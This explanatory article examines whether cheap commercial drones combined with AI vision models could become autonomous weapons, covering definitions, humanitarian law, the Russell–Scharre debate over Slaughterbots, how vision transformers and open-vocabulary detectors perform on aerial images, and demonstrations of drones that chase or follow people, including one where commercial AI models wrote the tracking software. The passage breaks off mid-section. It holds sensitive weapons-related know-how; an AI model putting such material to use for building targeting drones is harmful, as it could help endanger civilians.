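# Autonomous Weapons Built from Cheap Drones and AI Vision Models: Feasibility, Proliferation and the Policy Debate

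## What is an autonomous weapon, and what makes one cheap?

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Diplomats at the United Nations call such weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), while campaigners and newspapers often call them killer robots. Armed forces have used a few for decades, mostly large guns and missiles that only states could afford. The war in Ukraine, where small drones now carry out most strikes, has drawn attention to the possibility that somebody could assemble a weapon with the same abilities from a civilian drone, a small civilian computer and an image-recognition program.

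### Identify, select, engage

Identifying a target means working out what an object is, such as recognizing that a shape on the road is a tank. Selecting it means choosing that object, out of everything in view, to attack. Engaging it means using force against it. The U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines them with only two of these verbs, "select and engage". The UN negotiators' draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), uses all three.

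The missing verb matters less than one might expect. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that selection is the core of the definition. It distinguishes an autonomous weapon from software that only advises people and from a missile that flies to a target somebody has already chosen. Sari adds that no machine does all of the identifying or selecting. Before launch, people decide what category of thing to attack, build the description that the weapon will look for (its "target profile") and set how close a match has to be. The machine then determines whether a particular object matches. In Sari's example, people may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the weapon still has to determine whether the vehicle in front of its sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

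A weapon can be autonomous even if people wrote its target list, as the December 2025 draft states. Groups of targets are harder to classify. The chair of the talks, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put an understanding on record at the closing session on 4 September 2026, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. If the attackers have picked out a particular formation themselves, people have chosen the targets. If they have only named a class of objects and the system determines which members to attack, the weapon is autonomous. American policy makes the same distinction, under which an operator who picks out one formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, but an operator who names a model of tank has not.

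In den Bosch also noted that, under the UN wording, whether a system counts depends on what it can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. The word "lethal" doesn't narrow the category much either, because a weapon used only to destroy equipment still counts under the December draft.

Some writers set a far higher bar for autonomy than the one governments use in negotiations. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, reserves "true AI autonomy" for a machine that completes an entire mission without human instructions or outside data. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande similarly require a machine to take a goal, plan its own route, find the target and choose how to strike it. They write that nobody has fielded such a machine, but later in the paper they write that Russia is already fielding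 fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements could be true if "autonomous" means something different in each. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that the term has no settled meaning and that people routinely mix up its subcategories. Claims that autonomous weapons do or don't exist are therefore hard to assess without knowing which definition the speaker is using.

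### One flight, flown four ways

Suppose a military unit launches a small armed drone towards a road a few kilometres away, where it expects enemy armoured vehicles. Farm traffic uses the same road. The drone ends its flight by striking one vehicle. The key detail is when a person last makes a decision about that particular vehicle.

Under **remote control**, a pilot watches the drone's video, finds the vehicle, judges it to be military and steers the drone into it. The pilot can turn the drone away until the last second. This depends on a radio link, which Bondar and Mande call the tether. When jamming, hills or distance cut the link, most such drones fall or drift off course.

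With **terminal guidance**, the pilot finds and judges the vehicle as before, then marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the vehicle and steers the drone for the last stretch, so the drone can reach it even if the link drops. The pilot's decision now comes some seconds before impact, but it is still a decision to attack that particular vehicle. The U.S. Department of Defense classes such a weapon as semi-autonomous, provided the operator keeps control over the choice of target. The software can still lose the vehicle or drift onto a neighbouring one, but it does not judge what should be attacked.

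**Human supervision.** Here the drone searches the road by itself, and its software proposes a vehicle to a person who is watching. The weapon is not autonomous if it must wait for that person's approval to attack, because a human still selects the target. If it attacks unless the person objects, the machine has selected the target. US policy classifies this second arrangement as an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system," a type of autonomous weapon, even though the person can abort the attack.

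With **full autonomy**, the unit sets an area, a time limit and a description of what to attack, such as a type of vehicle, and then launches the drone. Nobody monitors it or makes any further decisions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), states that the user "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", or the exact time and place of the strike. If a tractor fits the description closely enough, nobody is in a position to notice the mistake.

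Many writers classify these weapons by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but these terms don't clearly mark which weapons are autonomous. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on the subject, equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous, whereas American policy would count many of the same weapons as autonomous. The entry also concedes that "on" and "out of" differ only in degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector. A commander can switch the gun off, but the entry classes it as out of the loop because, while on, it selects and engages targets by itself faster than anyone can follow. The off switch provides only weak supervision, because an attack can be over before the commander reaches it.

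The same airframe could make all four flights, since the differences lie mainly in software and in what the crew choose to delegate. This makes autonomy hard to see from outside, and sales language doesn't make it clearer. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses of AI that are both called "last mile" autonomy. In one, the weapon makes the final selection within tight limits that people have set. In the other, autonomous functions take over only when the link to the operator fails. A product sold as "last mile" may offer only terminal guidance or a good deal more.

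### Autonomy is not the same thing as AI

The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, which here means software that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by an engineer. According to a United Nations transcript, Nigeria's delegate praised the Geneva wording for being "technologically neutral". That neutrality is sensible because weapons were doing parts of the targeting job long before anyone had useful software of this kind.

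CNAS (2021), another Washington research institute, traces the development of American autonomous weapons back to SAGE, an air-defence network of the late 1950s. SAGE combined reports from radars around the edge of the country, automatically generated tracks of possible targets and showed operators which defences were in range. The operators gave the order to attack. Later, the network could send updates directly to the weapons without a person relaying them. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun used on US Navy ships since the 1970s, has an automatic mode in which it detects an incoming missile, checks it against criteria set by the crew, and fires without waiting for an order. People can supervise it, but they have little time to do so once a missile is approaching.

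The Israeli Harpy is closer to today's drones. It is a loitering munition, an aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the strike. Its operators don't need to know where any target is. According to the Lieber Institute article, the Harpy searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. Nearly anyone would call this an autonomous weapon, though matching a signal against a library requires no machine learning.

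One can also have the AI without the autonomy. Gospel, an Israeli system, uses AI to sift drone footage, intercepted messages and other surveillance data and to propose buildings and infrastructure as targets. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every strike, as Wood and colleagues report. If that is so, people may die as a result of what the software proposes, but it is not an autonomous weapon. (Whether the approval amounts to much is a separate question.)

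Lethality and price also vary independently. Phalanx is autonomous and expensive, and it usually shoots at missiles, which carry no people. A hobby drone with an explosive charge and a pilot at the controls is cheap and kills people, but it has no autonomy. A land mine is even cheaper and goes off without any human decision at that moment. Some definitions of autonomous weapons include mines, though American policy expressly excludes them. A camera drone that follows its owner down a ski slope is cheap and uses AI, but it is not a weapon.

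Wood and colleagues describe the early autonomous weapons as comparatively simple and constrained, and expect AI to allow longer and more open-ended deployments. This is largely because AI can recognise targets in camera images. An active air-defence radar, or a missile closing on a ship at great speed, gives off a signal that few civilian objects resemble. But on camera, an army truck looks much like any other truck, and it looks different in rain, from above or half under a tree. Engineers have never managed to write good rules for recognising one. Software that learns from examples does this far better, and cheap drones already carry cameras.

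### Three civilian products

A **commodity drone** is a light frame with electric motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and a flight controller. The flight controller is a small circuit that reads motion sensors many times a second and adjusts the motors to keep the drone level. The pilot only has to steer, so a beginner can learn to fly one in about an hour. People buy these drones to film weddings, survey crops, inspect roofs and race. The smartphone industry had already driven down the price of the sensors, cameras and batteries. Drones have since spread to war, and Bondar and Mande report that Ukraine fields around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. An ordinary drone sends a picture to its pilot but cannot identify what is in it.

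An **onboard computer** processes the drone's pictures on the drone itself. It is a circuit board, often small enough to fit in a palm, with a processor related to the one in a phone. Makers of robots, security cameras and cars wanted such boards because sending video to a distant data centre fails whenever the connection does, and even a working connection adds a delay that is too long for a car that needs to brake. Onboard processing also means that an armed drone can keep working after jamming has cut it off from its crew.

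An **image-recognition model** is a program, stored as a file of numbers, that labels what is in a picture. Developers train it on a large collection of photographs in which people have marked objects such as cars, dogs or bicycles, adjusting the numbers until its labels agree with the marks. The usual type is a detector, which finds objects from a fixed list of types and returns each one's position in the picture and a score for the strength of the match. Newer models built on the transformer, the design behind chatbots, can also take a description in words. Someone has to decide what score is high enough, and even a high score doesn't establish that the label is right or that the object is a lawful target. The same kind of model is used in phones to sort holiday photos, in shops to count stock and in cars to notice pedestrians. According to *Warfare*, the technique is very similar in cars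 and in weapons, although the training data may differ, so companies that improve consumer products also advance military technology.

The parts are cheap because civilian customers have already paid for the research and the factories, and copying a model file costs almost nothing. A working weapon also needs explosives, which shops don't sell, and testing. The U.S. Department of Defense requires realistic tests of its own autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Skipping that stage saves a builder a great deal of money but leaves the weapon's error rate unknown. Labor adds to the cost of pilot-flown drones. In Ukraine, by Bondar and Mande's count, it takes three to six people to put one onto a target, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision. Autonomy would reduce that cost by removing people who might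 notice that a target is a tractor.

### The law, and the treaty under which states discuss it

Whatever flies down that road, the attack has to comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules come up constantly in this debate:

- *Distinction*: attackers must tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the fighters and military objects.
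- *Proportionality*: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- *Precautions*: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapon.

These rules bind people, and they make the timing of the human decision a legal as well as a technical matter. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the specific object under attack, so a commander who launches a weapon against a class of objects cannot have finished verifying at launch. The Red Cross holds that humans must make the legal judgement at activation for every strike that might follow. It therefore wants strict limits on the targets, area and duration of any such mission.

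States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts or prohibits weapons its parties deem excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties work by consensus, so a single objector can hold up a decision. They have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint. A body called the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the drafting. Its final report, adopted in early September 2026, contains an agreed description of these weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) confirms. In den Bosch called it a "working characterization". It describes what the talks cover but leaves open whether states will accept binding obligations.

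## Why do some researchers expect cheap autonomous weapons to spread?

The Geneva talks deal mainly with what states may build and use. Some AI researchers worry just as much about everybody else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has argued since 2015 that cheap autonomous weapons could let a small group kill on a scale that now takes an army. Put in order, the steps of the argument are:

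1. The parts are civilian products, and they are cheap.
2. Software copies at no cost, so one working program can serve any number of weapons.
3. An autonomous weapon doesn't need an operator of its own.
4. The number of weapons one actor can use therefore grows with its money and not with its people.
5. Attacks on a large scale therefore come within reach of small actors.

The step from operators to money is a matter of arithmetic. The number of drones a group can fly at once is the smaller of two figures: how many it can afford and how many it can crew. Suppose a group has 60 members and enough money for 1,000 drones. If each drone takes four people, which is within the range Bondar and Mande give for Ukraine, the group can fly 15 at once and the other 985 stay in their boxes. If autonomy cut the labour to one person for every 20 drones, the same 60 people could handle 1,200, and money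 would become the limit. (The numbers are invented, apart from the crew size.)

Russell often compares autonomous weapons to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same task as often as needed. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that if machines can decide to kill, "you can have as much death as you want." The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) likewise lists the need for a human operator among the constraints on traditional weapons that AI removes.

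Zachary Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons and terrorism, doubts that one person could supervise more drones. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), he compares the job to that of a security guard, who can watch 50 video feeds because nothing happens in most of the corridors. On a battlefield everything moves and the enemy is hiding, so a supervisor can follow far fewer. Some light shows use more than 3,000 drones, but a central computer controls them and nobody is trying to stop them.

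Autonomy replaces a drone's pilot, but somebody still has to assemble, charge, move and launch every drone. For a group that also has to stay hidden, that work could be harder than the piloting. Campaigners sometimes overstate how much labor autonomy saves. The Future of Life Institute's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* claims that the harm depends "solely" on the number of weapons, and that a single person can activate a swarm of any size.

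Russell sees little use for autonomy in small attacks. Somebody making a few dozen weapons "may as well have human pilots", he told Crowder, because for now people fly them better. Autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands of weapons. So the argument is about an unusual kind of actor, one with very few people and a very large number of weapons. Russell and his critics disagree mainly about whether such an actor could exist.

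### From an open letter to a film

In April 2015, the argument that cheap autonomous weapons would spread was still mostly about states. Russell spoke as an AI expert at that year's CCW meeting in Geneva, which he describes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022). Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates said the weapons would be feasible in 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". Russell told the diplomats that small armed drones would end up as "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction", and that a shipping container might hold a million of them. He called this scenario speculative. He had hoped it would appeal to governments' self-interest, but the ambassadors who liked it were from Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, not the United States or Britain.

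That July, Russell and fellow AI researcher Toby Walsh announced an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among its first signatories, and Russell puts the later total at 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others. The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), describes autonomous weapons as feasible "within years, not decades". It predicts that they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no costly or rare raw materials. The signatories expected that if one major power pushed ahead, its rivals would follow, factories would mass-produce the weapons, and some would reach the black market and then terrorists, dictators and warlords. To prevent this, they asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

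The letter does not discuss people converting shop-bought drones at home, or one person launching thousands of drones. The second idea reached the public through *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes that Russell initiated and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, funded. It premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017. In the film, the head of an arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and kills, and offers to sell it in bulk. Unknown attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and university students. Russell told Crowder that the idea came partly from a meeting with a senior Pentagon official, who had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell was instead worried that people could launch as many of the weapons as they liked.

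Every drone in the film is computer-generated, but many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador in Geneva, however, angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

*Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell's May 2022 article for the World Economic Forum, made weapons built at home central to his case. Commercial drones could already avoid obstacles and follow a particular person. He argued that once anyone adapted that software for killing, there would be no practical way to stop it spreading, so governments would have to control the drones themselves. He proposed that manufacturers check their customers and build in kill switches, and that states watch for people buying parts in bulk.

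The article makes more modest claims about small attacks than the film does. Russell sees no obvious way to prevent them, but expects small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons to be about as dangerous as piloted ones. He thinks either kind might raise the death toll of an "atrocity" attack from two figures to three. He makes an exception for assassination, because a drone without a radio link leaves investigators nothing to trace. For him, "the real threat" is swarms that could cause tens of thousands of casualties, and eventually millions. By his account, a fully autonomous drone in 2022 still had to be about half a metre across to carry its computer and battery. The film's miniature version would need specialised chips that might come later.

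The two routes to proliferation need different remedies. If the weapons leak from arsenals, a treaty that stops states from producing them also keeps them from terrorists. Such a treaty does much less if people build the weapons from camera drones, because no arms factory is involved. Russell thinks the weapons can spread by both routes, so he wants both remedies.

### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons before joining CNAS, published a rebuttal a month after the film's release. *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017) calls the film effective as propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. Scharre did not dispute that the technology existed, but he objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones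 as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He said they ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied to Scharre in January 2018. They argued that autonomous weapons could plausibly become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and that Scharre's doubts about a ban did not fit the historical record. They also dismissed as wishful thinking the idea that an unregulated arms race would make people safer. Scharre answered in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that both sides agree on what is technically feasible but differ over how politics and human institutions will respond.

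Mass production of drones has gone further than Scharre's scepticism suggested, as the war in Ukraine shows. Grey and Segerie cite Replicator, an American programme that aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones by 2025. Bateman and Feldstein (2026), in *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, describe states and non-state groups as racing to mass-produce drones. But most of these drones differ from the weapon in the film. Many still need a pilot, and armies use them against soldiers, vehicles and infrastructure. Scharre still looks right on the narrower point that governments would not build tiny drones to kill civilians in large numbers.

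Three years after the film, a sceptic commenting on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* saw nobody publicly developing such drones, and inferred that the job was "really not so easy or useful". The inference is fair but limited, because Russell had told Crowder that building the film's drone in quantity would take a wartime crash programme of perhaps two years. The drone's absence might only mean that no government has wanted it enough to fund such a programme.

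Scharre's argument about defences has held up less well. "Every military technology has a countermeasure," he wrote, and he said the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or net small drones. He added that chicken wire would stop the drones in the film. Earlier that month, Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure. He said the Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, and that defensive swarms would have to be waiting almost everywhere someone might attack.

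Both men had a point. Jamming, which was on Scharre's list, stops most piloted drones, but it also gives armies a strong reason to buy drones that don't need a radio link, which encourages the autonomy that Russell fears. Cheap drones have also got through to well-defended countries. According to Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, inexpensive Iranian drone swarms did more damage than anything else to the critical infrastructure of the Gulf states during the war with Iran. This shows that defenders can fail against large numbers of drones, but it is weak evidence of what a terrorist cell could do, because Iran is a state with an arms industry, and an oil terminal is much bigger than a person and doesn't move.

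Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade autonomous weapons from terrorists, but not crude home-made ones. He was as pessimistic as Russell about the crude ones, writing that the technology for turning hobby drones into simple autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop". Russell's counterexample on military-grade weapons is the Kargu, a Turkish drone whose maker advertised autonomous attack. Citing the UN, he writes that Kargus reached non-state forces in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. Whether any of them chose its own target there is disputed. One such leak shows that states can fail to contain these weapons, but not that a group without a government behind it could get thousands.

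The two sides' forecasts differ most on large coordinated attacks. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) pointed to two recent attacks by non-state groups, one with 13 home-made drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on a Saudi-flagged tanker. He predicted more attacks, on a larger scale, with greater autonomy and eventually with drones that cooperate. But he thought it unlikely that such groups would ever reach the scale of "weapons of mass destruction". So far his forecast has held up better than the film's. Armed groups have taken to drones in large numbers, but no known attack by one has come anywhere near the death toll in *Slaughterbots*. Nine years is a short time to test the film's prediction, though, because Russell says only that it will come true "eventually".

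Some simpler forecasts are easier to check. The Russian ambassador's forecast of 25 to 30 years looks far too long if Bondar and Mande are right that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The researchers' forecast of "years, not decades" looks better, although Bateman and Feldstein were still asking in January 2026 why full autonomy had not appeared. Whether it has appeared depends partly on the definition used. Russell also put the odds of a ban within a decade at "less than 50/50", and there is still no treaty with a year of that decade left.

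### Which steps need evidence

Cheap parts and free copying are the best established of the five steps, leaving aside explosives and testing. Whether the copied program works is a separate question, but Russell argues that it doesn't have to be very reliable. Mistakes are unacceptable in a self-driving car, but he says a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, and anyone worried about failure could send three. If the three failed independently, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. But identical copies of one program don't fail independently, because they share the same faults, and an image that fools one is likely to fool all of them. Kallenborn adds that drones that share information can pass a single mistake on to the whole swarm.

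How much reliability matters depends on who is attacking. An army that means to obey the law of armed conflict needs a weapon that can tell soldiers from civilians, but a terrorist who wants to kill a crowd doesn't. Poor accuracy might hold back such armies for longer than the people Russell is most worried about, except in assassinations, where the attacker wants to kill a particular person.

Judging whether weapons really work without operators requires looking at events in Ukraine, Libya and elsewhere, and at what current vision models can do on a small computer. The foreword to a United Nations paper on the subject says there is no technical barrier to deployment, and warns that the weapons could particularly attract "unsophisticated and unscrupulous" non-state actors. But a group that has to build its own weapons may be unable to make one that a state could deploy.

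The last step in the argument, from many weapons to mass attacks by small actors, is the weakest, and better AI would not strengthen it. A group would have to buy tens of thousands of drones, obtain explosives for them, and store and launch them without an informer, a customs officer or a supplier noticing. Russell himself assumes that governments could catch people at this stage, since he wants intelligence agencies to look for stockpiles and assembly lines. Recent work by AI researchers does little to help assess this step. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, for example, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) call on the field to lead research into arms control, but they define military AI as the systems of national armed forces, which excludes small actors.

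## What does a transformer-based vision model add to a drone?

Being able to copy software for free helps a small group only if someone has made a program worth copying. Teaching a detector to recognise a new kind of object takes hundreds or thousands of labelled photographs. Some models built on the transformer, a neural network design that relates every part of its input to every other part, need only a description in words. If that works from the air, building an autonomous weapon takes much less skill than it used to. Tests on civilian drones suggest that it works only partly, and that transformers have so far helped people more with writing a drone's software than with recognising objects below it.

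### Patches, tokens and attention

A digital picture is a grid of coloured dots, or pixels. A vision transformer cuts the grid into small squares called patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and converts each patch into a token, which is a list of several hundred numbers. The token also encodes the patch's position in the picture. A single token isn't very informative, because a dark curve in one patch could belong to a tyre, a tunnel mouth or a shadow.

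The network adds context by mixing in information from all the other tokens. This operation is called attention, and its formula is:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The network calculates three more lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. The tables Q, K and V hold these lists, with one row per token. Roughly speaking, a query encodes what context would help to interpret a patch, a key encodes what context the patch can supply to others, and a value holds the information it passes on. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ (K turned on its side) compares every query with every key and gives a score for each pair of tokens. Scores tend to grow with d, the number of entries in a query or key, so dividing by √d keeps them in a workable range. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of all the values.

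Suppose the dark curve scores 2 with a patch showing a wheel hub, 1 with one showing a mudguard and 0 with one showing sky. Softmax converts these scores to weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The curve's new token therefore takes about two thirds of its added context from the wheel hub and very little from the sky, so a tyre becomes the most likely interpretation. The network learns in training which patches matter to which, without rules written by engineers, and repeats this weighting over a dozen or more layers.

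Older image networks start from neighbouring pixels and need many layers to connect distant parts of a picture. A transformer can connect opposite corners in its first layer, but it pays for this in computation. With 16-pixel patches, a square image 640 pixels on a side gives 40 × 40 = 1,600 tokens, and comparing all of them with each other takes about 2.6 million comparisons. An image 1,280 pixels on a side gives 6,400 tokens and about 41 million comparisons. Doubling the resolution has multiplied the comparisons by sixteen. (Much of the network's other work grows only fourfold, so the total rises by something in between.)

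This matters more on a drone than on a desktop computer. From a height, a car may be only 20 pixels long, barely more than one patch, so a sharper image helps, but the computer that processes it runs on the same battery as the motors. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large part of its civilian drone's delay to this image stage, mainly because of the number of comparisons. The system therefore discards patches that have little to do with the drone's instructions, such as sky. Together with other efficiency measures, this made the model seven to nine times faster.

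### Describing an object instead of labelling it

A model can work from a description because of how it was trained. The transformer design alone doesn't explain this ability, since many detectors are transformers too. If a detector's list of objects doesn't include ambulances, it can't report one, even in clear view, until someone retrains it on labeled pictures of them.

A vision-language model learns from hundreds of millions of pictures paired with text, mostly from the web. Training adjusts the network until a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. A user can then type a phrase that was not a predefined category, and the model looks for parts of the image whose numbers are close to those of the phrase. Some of these models, called open-vocabulary detectors, only draw boxes around what they find. Others resemble chatbots and can also answer questions about a scene.

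*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) illustrates the civilian appeal with a disaster team that needs to find overturned vehicles or temporary shelters, which nobody thought to put on a detector's list. In a weapon, the target profile could in principle be a sentence describing the target.

Tsourveloudis then tested whether this works on aerial images, and mostly it didn't. Five open-vocabulary detectors, none trained on aerial images, searched 3,592 drone and satellite pictures containing 86,558 objects in 80 categories. The best model found about a quarter of the objects, and 69% of its detections were wrong. The two fastest models found about 2%.

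Much of the poor performance came from searching for too many categories at once. When one model searched for all 80, it found 218 objects in the whole collection. Tsourveloudis then gave it only the categories present in each picture, about three on average. Its score on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms rose fifteenfold, though it still missed 96% of the objects.

The test is harsh. "Vehicle" and "pickup truck" are separate categories, as are chimneys with and without smoke. Satellite images show objects from directly above, while a low-flying drone often sees their sides, as in the models' training images. Results also varied widely across the test's image collections, from a combined score of 53% on one to 12% on another. The strongest general models of late 2026 are newer than any of the five tested and may well do better. Still, the test shows that good performance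 on ordinary photographs doesn't carry over to aerial images.

Labelled examples close much of the gap. In *OS-W2S* (2025), an open-vocabulary detector scored 7.7% on aerial images with no training on them, 17.8% after broad training on aerial images, and 57.3% after a further round of training. These results count against the idea that a description can replace labelling. But the paper's main contribution is software that uses vision-language models to write the labels automatically, so labelling is coming to require less human work anyway.

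Small detectors have a clear advantage when the list of objects is short and known beforehand, because they are fast and use all of their limited capacity to tell those few classes apart. Among the open-vocabulary models that Tsourveloudis compared, the most accurate processed 8.5 images a second, while the two compact ones processed 52 and 65 but found almost nothing. Large chatbot-style models are also often less precise at locating small objects than detectors designed for aerial images.

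How much these errors matter depends on whether a person checks the results. Tsourveloudis thinks the model with two false alarms per find could be acceptable for search and rescue, because an operator can quickly dismiss a false alarm and missing a survivor is far worse. He rules out using the model without a person checking its results, which is how an autonomous weapon would have to use it.

### Following directions

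Researchers have tried to get drones to follow spoken or written directions as well as find objects in images. An example is "fly past the church, turn at the car park and stop by the red roof". This task is called aerial vision-and-language navigation. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and attributes the greater difficulty of navigating in the air than on the ground to two things: a drone moves in three dimensions, and the same landmark can look completely different after a climb or a turn. Four of the survey's six authors work at the Chinese Academy of Military Sciences, although the uses it lists are city patrols, deliveries and firefighting.

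Progress has been quick. Xia and colleagues report that early systems succeeded less than 10% of the time in places they hadn't seen in training. Wu and colleagues report success rates of 78% and 77% on two public benchmarks, and 92.7% on their own set of navigation tasks, which include finding an object and moving to one side of it.

Those percentages depend on a generous definition of success. On AerialVLN, one of the two benchmarks, a flight succeeds if it ends within 20 metres of the goal. This shows that the drone understood the directions and reached the right building. But a row of parked cars fits inside a 20-metre circle, so the score doesn't measure whether a model could find one particular car. Some papers also count flights that come within 20 metres at any point, which includes drones that reach the goal and fly past it.

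The better systems give the language model only part of the work. In Wu and colleagues' design, it only decides where to go next. A conventional planner, with no machine learning, works out a safe path and issues flight commands more than 200 times a second. *From Semantic Grounding to Decision Optimization* (2026) uses a conventional detector to pick out objects in the current view and a vision-language model to choose the drone's next action. The large model is usually the slowest component.

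A hobby project shows how slow a general-purpose AI model can be at controlling a drone. Oleksandr Gorpynich, a developer, had Anthropic's Claude fly a $100 drone through a doorway to find a picture on a wall, without a floor plan. *Dev let Claude fly a $100 sensorless drone with no floor plan* (Downing, 2026) reports that Claude needed 5.6 seconds to choose each move and that each step took nine seconds in total. A separate safety program had to approve every move to prevent collisions. A nine-second step is fine in a quiet hallway, but outdoors a car at 50 km/h covers 125 metres in that time.

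Claude also runs in a data centre, so jamming would stop a drone that depends on it, just as it stops a piloted one. A model small enough to run on the drone avoids this problem. Krishnan and Ting write in a preprint on how people command drones that a drone in 2026 can carry a vision-language model on board and take its goals in ordinary language. Xia and colleagues still list running models on board among the field's open problems. Both can be right, because the models that fit on a small drone are much less capable than those in data centres, and engineers have to shrink them further to make them fast enough.

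### How much skill is still needed?

The best-known demonstration in this debate used an object-detection model, not a vision-language model. In March 2024 Luis Wenus, an entrepreneur and engineer, posted a video of a small drone that chased people. He had started the project "as a game". He and another engineer, Robert Lukoszko, used the model to find people and sent the drone towards them at full speed. They also added facial recognition that worked at short range. Wenus said the work took a few hours. Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours* reports his warning that someone could add explosives and that large public events had no defences against such drones. Although Wenus calls himself an "open source absolutist", he declined to publish the code.

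The drone carried no weapon, and the few hours are his own estimate. The demonstration is still good evidence that two engineers could make a drone pursue people in 2024 without a foundation model. Ready-made detectors could already recognize people, because makers of cars and security cameras need that, so a foundation model's ability to find objects from a typed description would have added little.

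Armies, by contrast, want to recognise particular military equipment, which ready-made detectors seldom include, but they can pay for labelling. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) cites a dataset of Chinese origin for training a detector to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. It argues that specialised systems like this are a more immediate military concern than the largest language models. Detecting objects from a description would therefore make a difference only to a fairly narrow group of people, who want to find something unusual and cannot afford to label pictures of it. That is also where the models' aerial results are weakest.

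Foundation models have lowered the barrier more by writing drone software than by serving as the drone's vision system. In August 2026, OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* summarised an evaluation in which widely available models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies wrote the software for a cheap consumer drone. The drone then used facial recognition to follow a person around a house, steering through doorways and around lamps. Two years earlier, Wenus had needed a fellow engineer's help to build something similar, although his drone was faster.

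AI models appear to help less with hardware. In *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), a non-expert reporter made quick progress where chatbots could help with software, but assembly took months and the help of hired specialists, and the drone crashed. One reporter's failure doesn't show how a more experienced builder would do, but it fits the rest of the evidence, in which the models help most with work done entirely on a computer.

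### Orders in plain English

Language models could also let one person direct more drones. Kallenborn objected that the supervisor of a large swarm can follow only so many video feeds. The supervisor could instead give orders to a program that manages the individual drones.

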